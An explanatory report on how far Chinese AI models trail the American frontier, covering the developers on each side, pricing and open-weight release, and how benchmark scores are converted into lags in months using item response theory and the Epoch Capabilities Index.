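# The capability lead over Chinese AI models: how it is measured, and whether slowing down can extend it

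## What is the lead over Chinese models, and why does its size matter?

The capability lead over Chinese AI models is the gap between the most capable American AI models and the most capable Chinese ones. American companies have held the lead since at least late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Commentators usually state it in months, and most figures cited in 2025 and 2026 fall between three and nine. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States cite the short lead as a reason not to slow down. People who want a slowdown need to know how much time the United States could lose before Chinese companies caught up.

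### Models, benchmarks and weights

The models in this report are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write, answer questions, produce code or carry out longer tasks on a computer. What a model does depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A large model in 2026 can have more than two trillion parameters. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. A frontier model is one at or near that level, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

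Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with the frontier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs, with a scoring rule. The company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. The platform Arena instead asks people to vote between two models' answers, shown side by side, and turns the votes into a ranking.

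Customers can use a model through an API (application programming interface) or download an open-weight model. With an API, the customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and receives the output, usually for a price per token (a word or a fragment of one). The developer keeps the model, so it can refuse requests, close accounts or change the price. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own hardware and modify them, and the developer cannot take them back. Journalists often call such models "open source", though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, objected in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that there is no source code to open, only numbers.

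*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (The Business Times, August 2026) describes two users whose access to AI models differs. A video creator in Chengdu prefers Anthropic's Claude for complex coding, but Anthropic does not serve China, so he connects through a virtual private network, pays an intermediary and keeps losing his accounts. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles runs a Chinese model on a local server, where nobody can block it, and finds it as good as Claude for around 70 per cent of his daily work.

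### The developers on each side

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, divides the American field into companies founded to build models and older technology giants that started building them later. The first group includes OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which some recent reports call SpaceXAI. The most prominent giants are Google (Gemini) and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Gul sees the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

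The Chinese field is wider, and its developers have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai (Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred kinds of product, released its first MiMo model only in 2025. Gul reports that within twelve months the series accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan also train their own models. Gul concludes that China would stay in contention even if one or two of its developers failed.

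Chinese developers have far less money and computing power, however. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The four largest American cloud companies expect to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, according to ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models*.

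That shortage partly explains why so many Chinese developers publish their weights. A company with few chips cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres, but users who download a model supply their own hardware. Publishing weights also helps a latecomer spread its models. The security firm Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that open release likely helps Chinese models spread more widely than proprietary American ones. It also removes one obstacle to trust, since a company unwilling to send customer data to an outside developer can run the model on its own machines.

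The leading American developers have more to lose by publishing their models' weights. They have spent far more on training and earn it back by charging for access, but competitors can host and sell a model once its weights are public. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that begin with open weights often stop releasing them once they need to make a profit. He also said that if a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, he does not want China to obtain it, whether by theft or by publication.

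Neither side releases all its models the same way, and both sides' practices may be changing. Meta and Nvidia have released open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) notes that Alibaba made its large Qwen 4 model available only through an API. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites sources who said in July 2026 that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models and had discussed the matter in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

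### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that after ChatGPT appeared, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead. That confidence ended on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with o1, then OpenAI's best model for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of about $6 million. The following week, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared the release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

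Amodei thought people were overreacting. He told ChinaTalk that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's models fit this trend. To him, the new development was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to work at or near the frontier. Recorded Future preferred a different Cold War comparison, the "missile gap". American leaders had long relied on inaccurate figures for Soviet missiles, until satellite photographs provided reliable ones in 1961.

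The pattern repeated in mid-2026. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and admirers in Silicon Valley said it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model plans and carries out many steps with little human guidance. On 17 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and claimed it beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The announcement hurt Moonshot's Chinese competitors first, and Z.ai's shares fell 28 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. Chow reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time".

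The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test soon found K3 far behind frontier models at cyber tasks, and that K3 was also weak at mathematics. A model can rank near the top of popular rankings and still trail badly in fields they barely cover.

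K3's high ranking did not last either. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese-developed model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that difference may come from tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse. Even so, K3's few weeks near the top seem to reflect a gap between two rounds of American releases more than a lasting change.

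### How widely the stated leads differ

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published in April by the House Select Committee on the CCP, opens with a remark from an unnamed American AI executive that some in the industry claimed an 18-month lead, but the truth was "closer to three months". A month later, Recorded Future estimated three to six months. Its estimate at least had a stated basis, chiefly Elo scores, which rate models' strength from head-to-head comparisons such as Arena's votes.

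David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", also put China three to six months behind in June 2025, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. In June 2026, after leaving that post, he put the lead at six to nine months in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By his estimates the lead had grown considerably, but both times he concluded that the race was close and that heavy regulation could make the US lose it.

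In the same month as that interview, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited Stanford's annual AI Index as evidence that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. Brookings had put the lead at "several months or more" that spring. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described it as nanoseconds. By December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the lag at about six to seven months, drawing on the research organisation Epoch AI.

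Some of this spread reflects real changes in the lead, which narrows when a strong Chinese model appears and widens with the next American one. Some of it comes from measuring different things, such as voters' preferences or scores on hard tests. The interests of the people making the estimates also play a part. 80,000 Hours points out that Huang's remedy for a close race is to sell China more Nvidia chips, and that Sacks pushed in office to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while, according to The New York Times, he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his position. These interests don't make their estimates wrong, but neither man has offered a method that anyone could check.

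### Why a few months matter

Sacks makes the usual argument against strict regulation, which is that the United States is only months ahead. He argues that rules such as an approval process like the one for new medicines would delay American developers by months. Chinese developers would keep going, so the lead would disappear, and an authoritarian government might come to control the most powerful technology available. "So really, every month counts," he told Fox Business. Amodei is far more worried than Sacks about the dangers of AI, but in early 2025 he too called the claim that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct". He concluded that the United States should first widen its lead by denying China advanced chips, then use part of that lead for safety.

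The size of the lead therefore matters to both camps, though it is unclear what size would satisfy them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes speaking to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead as a condition for slowing down. When Qian asked how big it would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian suspects that in practice they would always want a bigger one.

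Commercial pressure pushes the same way. Chinese models can take business from frontier companies without reaching the frontier themselves, if they are good enough for the job and much cheaper. In August 2026 Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, against $10 for Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5. Chinese models are typically 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to figures from the consultancy Juniper Research reported by ITPro. Even Kimi K3, the most expensive Chinese model yet when it launched, cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

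Customers are moving work away from leading providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose share of work on OpenRouter fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent in a year. AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of one GPT-5.6 version by 80 per cent and another by 20 per cent. Anthropic then dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

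These figures can make the threat look larger than it is. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and its data exclude requests that customers send straight to OpenAI or Anthropic. Even on OpenRouter, American models still bring in more money. The Business Times reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were far from the norm in large companies and that many of the executives interviewed were still experimenting. The best model still commands a premium, which gives a frontier developer reason to worry about slowing down. If customers pay extra because Claude or GPT is months ahead, a company that gives up that lead loses part of its income, and with it some of the money for its next model.

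A small lead also raises a safety concern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a Singaporean newspaper that widely available Chinese models of comparable capability could get around American AI rules altogether. If Washington restricted a dangerous capability in American models, and an open-weight model with the same capability arrived half a year later, the restriction would have delayed access to it by half a year.

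It remains to be settled how to measure the lead, which informed people have disagreed about by a factor of six, and whether slowing down must shrink it. Sacks's argument depends on Chinese developers advancing at the same speed whatever American developers do. ChinaTalk disputes this because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models, partly through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The answer may also depend on the kind of slowing. A training slowdown deliberately slows the growth of capability, for instance by limiting computing power, and a full pause is its extreme form. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public for longer while its developer continues building the next one.

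## How is a difference in test scores turned into a lead in months?

The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's comparison of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). On Arena's broader text leaderboard, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

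All these results compare models on a single day, so they don't measure a lead in months. A model in third place might be three weeks or a year behind the leader, depending on how quickly the models above it came out. To convert scores into months, an analyst needs a scale on which a point means the same thing from year to year, and the dates on which the frontier passed each level.

### The score gap and the two lags

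Let *U*(*t*) be the highest score that any American model had reached by date *t*, and *C*(*t*) the highest score that any Chinese-developed model had reached by then. The score gap is the difference between them, in points:

score gap = *U*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now:

backward-looking lag = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the last date on which *U*(*s*) was no higher than *C*(*t*)

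The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level:

forward-looking lag = *u* − *t*, where *u* is the first date on which *C*(*u*) is at least as high as *U*(*t*)

Suppose the American frontier rises by one point a month and stands at 60 in July, when the best Chinese model scores 54. The score gap is six points. The frontier stood at 54 in January, so the backward-looking lag is six months. If Chinese models gain only half a point a month, they will need a year to reach 60, and the forward-looking lag is twelve months. When both sides move at steady rates, the arithmetic reduces to two divisions:

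backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the leader's rate of progress

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the follower's rate of progress

The two lags are equal only if both sides advance at the same speed. An analyst can calculate the backward-looking lag from past scores and dates alone, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast. It depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research, as the independent analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). For that reason, "the gap" in public debate nearly always means the backward-looking lag.

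The policy question is usually about the forward-looking lag, which is how long the United States has before China can do what the best American model does today. The backward-looking figure is a good estimate of that lag only if Chinese developers match the past pace of American developers, and this assumption gets weaker if either side deliberately slows down.

### Item response theory

Percentages on a single test make a poor scale because any one test separates models only within a limited range of ability, and AI models often move through that range in months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. On WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, o1 and its successor o3 would probably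 both get nearly everything right.

Item response theory makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, by estimating the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. It was developed in education to compare pupils who had sat different papers. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on an old test and model B scores 30 per cent on a new one. A third model takes both, scoring 90 per cent on the old test and 20 per cent on the new. The third model is stronger than A and weaker than B, so B is stronger than A. With enough overlaps, a computer can place every model and every test on one scale. It starts with a guess for each ability and difficulty, works out the scores those guesses imply, and adjusts the guesses until the implied scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

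The simplest version is the one that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's AI testing centre. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88 per cent. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so each added unit of ability multiplies them by e, or about 2.7, whatever the task. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the same convention as chess Elo ratings. A gain of 200 points therefore multiplies them by the square root of ten,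 or about three.

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 61 per cent, and if V4 Pro solves it 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 99 per cent. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a much larger gap in scores on one benchmark than on another, depending on how hard the tasks are.

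For this evaluation, CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, treating each task as a separate exam question. It gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. It also gave the AI models comparable token budgets and tools, since a model can often solve more problems when it is allowed to use more tokens.

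Statisticians call this a Rasch model, or a one-parameter logistic model, because each task is described by a single number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, attributes its special standing partly to the sufficiency of sum scores. If two test-takers attempt the same tasks, then under the model the number each one solves contains all the information in the data about their abilities, and it doesn't matter which tasks they solved. This simplicity depends on the assumption that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally sharply.

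### How the Epoch Capabilities Index adds a slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drops that assumption. Epoch AI takes the overall score on a benchmark as its basic unit instead of the single task, and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. As an example, Epoch compares two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50 per cent on both.

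| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Two models with ECIs of 140 and 150 would be 20 percentage points apart on WeirdML and 47 apart on ARC-AGI. A news report could make them look close or far apart depending on which test it cited, even if it quoted the scores accurately.

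The formula does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit. The predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 50 points, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues, whose paper set out the original method, fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch AI now sets the published scale with two models instead, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI point is therefore one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR.

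The original paper fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch updates the data as results come in, and now includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The fitting procedure gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish between models, whereas CAISI sets the weights for its five fields by hand.

Both scales rely on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. Their formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

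The lag can differ from one field to another. On its overall scale, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Going by release dates, the lag was about six months overall and about four in cyber.

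### From points to months

The ECI calculation uses no release dates, so nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily. The frontier has done so anyway. According to Epoch AI, it has advanced along a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate the frontier gains a point about every 26 days, and a score gap converts to a lag as follows:

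lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ 14

In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.33 points and Claude Fable 5, the frontier model when K3 came out, scored 162.48. The gap of 5.15 points converts to 4.4 months. Models without step-by-step reasoning had improved by only six points a year, and at that pace the same gap would equal a lag of more than ten months. The lag in months depends on both the score gap and how fast the frontier was moving, so it can shrink when progress speeds up even if the score gap stays the same.

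A difference in percentage points on one benchmark is hard to convert into time because benchmarks have different slopes. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about two and a half years to climb from 20 to 80 per cent on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, but eleven months on one with ARC-AGI's.

### Models arrive in steps

The frontier score stays flat for weeks and then jumps, so there may be no day on which it equaled K3's score and from which an analyst could count the months. In Epoch's September data, no frontier model matches K3's 157.33 points. The frontier model just below K3 is GPT-5.3 Codex, which has 156.22 points and was released on 5 February 2026. The one just above is GPT-5.4 Pro, which has 158.55 points and was released on 5 March.

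scaling01 describes three ways around this. One is to count from the model just above. K3 came out on 16 July, so this gives 4.4 months, which is too short, because K3 hadn't actually reached GPT-5.4 Pro's level. Another is to count from the model just below, which gives 5.3 months. That is too long, because K3 was better than GPT-5.3 Codex. An analyst can also split the difference in proportion to the scores, and for K3 that comes to about 4.9 months.

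The remaining way is to draw a trend line through the frontier models and read off when it reached the follower's score. Epoch's line passes K3's score of 157.33 around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3's release. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the answer depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses. And if K3 marked a real acceleration in China, a line drawn through two years of data would be slow to show it.

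In its own comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The time since then is the lag for that day, and Epoch averages it over all days. The averaging matters because the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops at once.

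In Epoch's September scores, for example, the best Chinese-developed model on 15 July 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.55 points. The United States had passed that level on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro, so the lag was 7.1 months. K3 came out on 16 July and cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the data, it had grown to 5.9 months. The score gap between the two frontiers didn't change in those six weeks, since no American model in the data had beaten Fable 5 either. The lag is therefore at the lowest point of its cycle on the day of a big Chinese release.

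### The Kimi K3 calculation

scaling01's article appeared soon after K3's launch, before Epoch had published a score for the model. It measured the lag on two scales, and the results are those of one independent analyst, partly resting on estimated scores.

On the first scale, the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 (49 days old) and Fable 5 (37 days old). That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

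The second scale was the ECI, and scaling01 first had to estimate K3's score on it. One estimate was based on K3's Artificial Analysis score, because scores on the two scales rise and fall together. The Artificial Analysis index has a ceiling of 100, which squeezes strong models together, while the ECI has no ceiling, so scaling01 stretched the ends of the index before comparing the two. This gave K3 about 158.3 points. After Epoch posted its first results for K3, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's own published scores to calculate the ECI directly. This gave 155.53, just above GPT-5.3 Codex on the scores available at the time.

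| Scale | Counting from the frontier model just above K3 | Counting from the one just below | Comparing trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 months | 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The trend-line figures are longer because they measure the gap between the lines fitted to Chinese and American models, so a single strong release moves them only a little. The difference between the two rows is larger. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. Depending on the test, K3 was ahead of every American model, six weeks behind or more than seven months behind.

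The forecast also depends on the scale. If scaling01's trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never cross on the ECI. scaling01 trusts the ECI more as a measure of general capability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI does seem better for judging who leads at the frontier, though a company choosing a model for office work might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

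For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 as part of its Glasswing project. Anthropic published results only on its own version of the ECI, so scaling01 converted them to Epoch's scale, getting about 161 points with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch. If the target is held at 161, uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone gives a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

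The eleven months run from April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. Counted from K3's launch in July, the remaining wait is under eight months. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, so counting from then would add six weeks to the eleven months. The choice of trend line matters even more. Lines fitted only to Moonshot's models or only to Z.ai's, rather than to the whole Chinese frontier, reach 161 in the last days of December 2026, which cuts the forward-looking lag to between eight and nine months.

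The backward-looking result has some outside support. In *On Kimi K3*, another commentator, thezvi, judged without using a formula that the model was at least four months behind the frontier overall, with a median guess of six. Epoch later revised the model's score to 157.33, which is still between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months didn't change.

### How large the error is

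A range like 4.4 to 5.3 months covers only the uncertainty that comes from stepwise releases. It isn't a full margin of error, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the scores, which are estimated from a limited number of benchmarks.

An early edition of Epoch AI's data gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, a score of 144.60 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 140.97 to 147.18. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 5.3 months to cover the 6.21 points in that interval, so the uncertainty about this score was about as large as many of the lags that people quote. By September 2026 Epoch AI had narrowed the interval to 144.77 to 147.68, which is still equivalent to two and a half months. The central estimate had also risen by nearly two points, enough to shorten the model's lag by more than six weeks.

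K3's September interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If its score is at the bottom of that range, the first American model to beat it was GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and the lag was 7.1 months. If its score is at the top, the first was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and the lag was 2.8 months. By this measure, K3 was probably around five months behind, but it could have been anywhere from three to seven.

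This simple calculation probably overstates the error somewhat, because it changes K3's score but keeps the American scores fixed. Epoch refits all the scores together whenever new results arrive, and they tend to shift in the same direction. scaling01 used scores of 155.53 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5. In Epoch's September edition, both were about two points higher, and the gap had grown only from 4.5 points to just over 5.

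For the same reason, the scores being compared should come from the same edition. If K3's preliminary score of 155.53 were compared with the September scores, K3 would fall below GPT-5.3 Codex, and its lag would appear to grow to between 5.3 and 7.1 months even though the model had not changed.

### Why an eight-point gap can go with a four-month lag

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average 8 ECI points below the frontier and four months behind it. These two figures seem inconsistent at first, because at 14 points a year the frontier needs about seven months to gain 8 points. The frontier's actual record matches that rate. On the scores Epoch used in this analysis, GPT-5 had 150 points in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.73 seven months later, in March 2026.

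Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it used a method called the bootstrap. It drew many random samples from its benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculated every model's ECI for each sample. Epoch treated an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if it had the higher ECI in at least 5 per cent of the samples, even if it had the lower ECI in the rest.

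Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how this affects the dates. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60 points in Epoch's analysis. The first frontier model with a clearly higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, with 153.45 points. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 154.19 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex in February with 155.89. Suppose K2.6 beat each of the first two in just over 5 per cent of the samples, but beat GPT-5.3 Codex in less than 5 per cent. Its lag would then be counted from February and would be less than two and a half months. The score gap would stay the same, because Epoch calculates it by averaging the differences between the central estimates.

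When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month or so probably comes from the gaps between releases, because Epoch counts from the frontier model just above the open-weight one, which gives a shorter lag.

The four-month figure is therefore roughly the shortest lag consistent with the benchmark scores. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the most likely lag for open-weight models in early 2026. Both figures come from the same scores for the same models, so the difference between them isn't evidence that the gap has narrowed.

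## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the American frontier. For general capability, the usual estimate is six or seven months. Nearly all of these estimates are backward-looking lags, and they come mainly from Epoch AI, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI has estimated the lag for cyber tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking into networks.

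### Epoch AI's series since 2023

American developers trained every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. These figures use data through December 2025.

The longest lag probably dates from early in the period. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. If Chinese developers took until May 2024 to match GPT-4, that would explain a lag of 14 months. The seven-month average would then include an unusually long early lag, and it may slightly overstate the usual lag in 2025 and 2026.

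Epoch estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026, or six months by the stricter definition of catching up. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch later put the gap between GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

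### CAISI's evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

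CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. It found K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking solved 56 per cent of tasks, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40 per cent, against 47 per cent for Opus 4 and 74 per cent for GPT-5. CAISI again did not estimate the lag in months. But Opus 4 scored higher on both tests and had come out five and a half months before K2 Thinking, so the lag in software engineering and hacking must have been longer than that.

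In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing any results. DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them. On the first, a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. On the second, CAISI's own PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On science and mathematics, V4 Pro was within a few points of Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. Most of the six-month disagreement is therefore due to the choice of tests.

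Z.ai and CAISI disagreed in much the same way about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which implies a lag of less than two months. CAISI's July 2026 assessment implied a lag of about six months overall and about four months in cyber. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

The estimated lag fell from eight months to six, which may be due more to changes in the tests than to better models. GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro only at cyber. On all seven non-cyber benchmarks that CAISI reported for both, the two models scored within about two percentage points of each other. CAISI nevertheless matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. The July assessment also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields, and added a new cyber test.

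### The British and joint cyber tests

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports two kinds of test on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. One kind uses 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. The tasks range from ones for people with little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years of it, and each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

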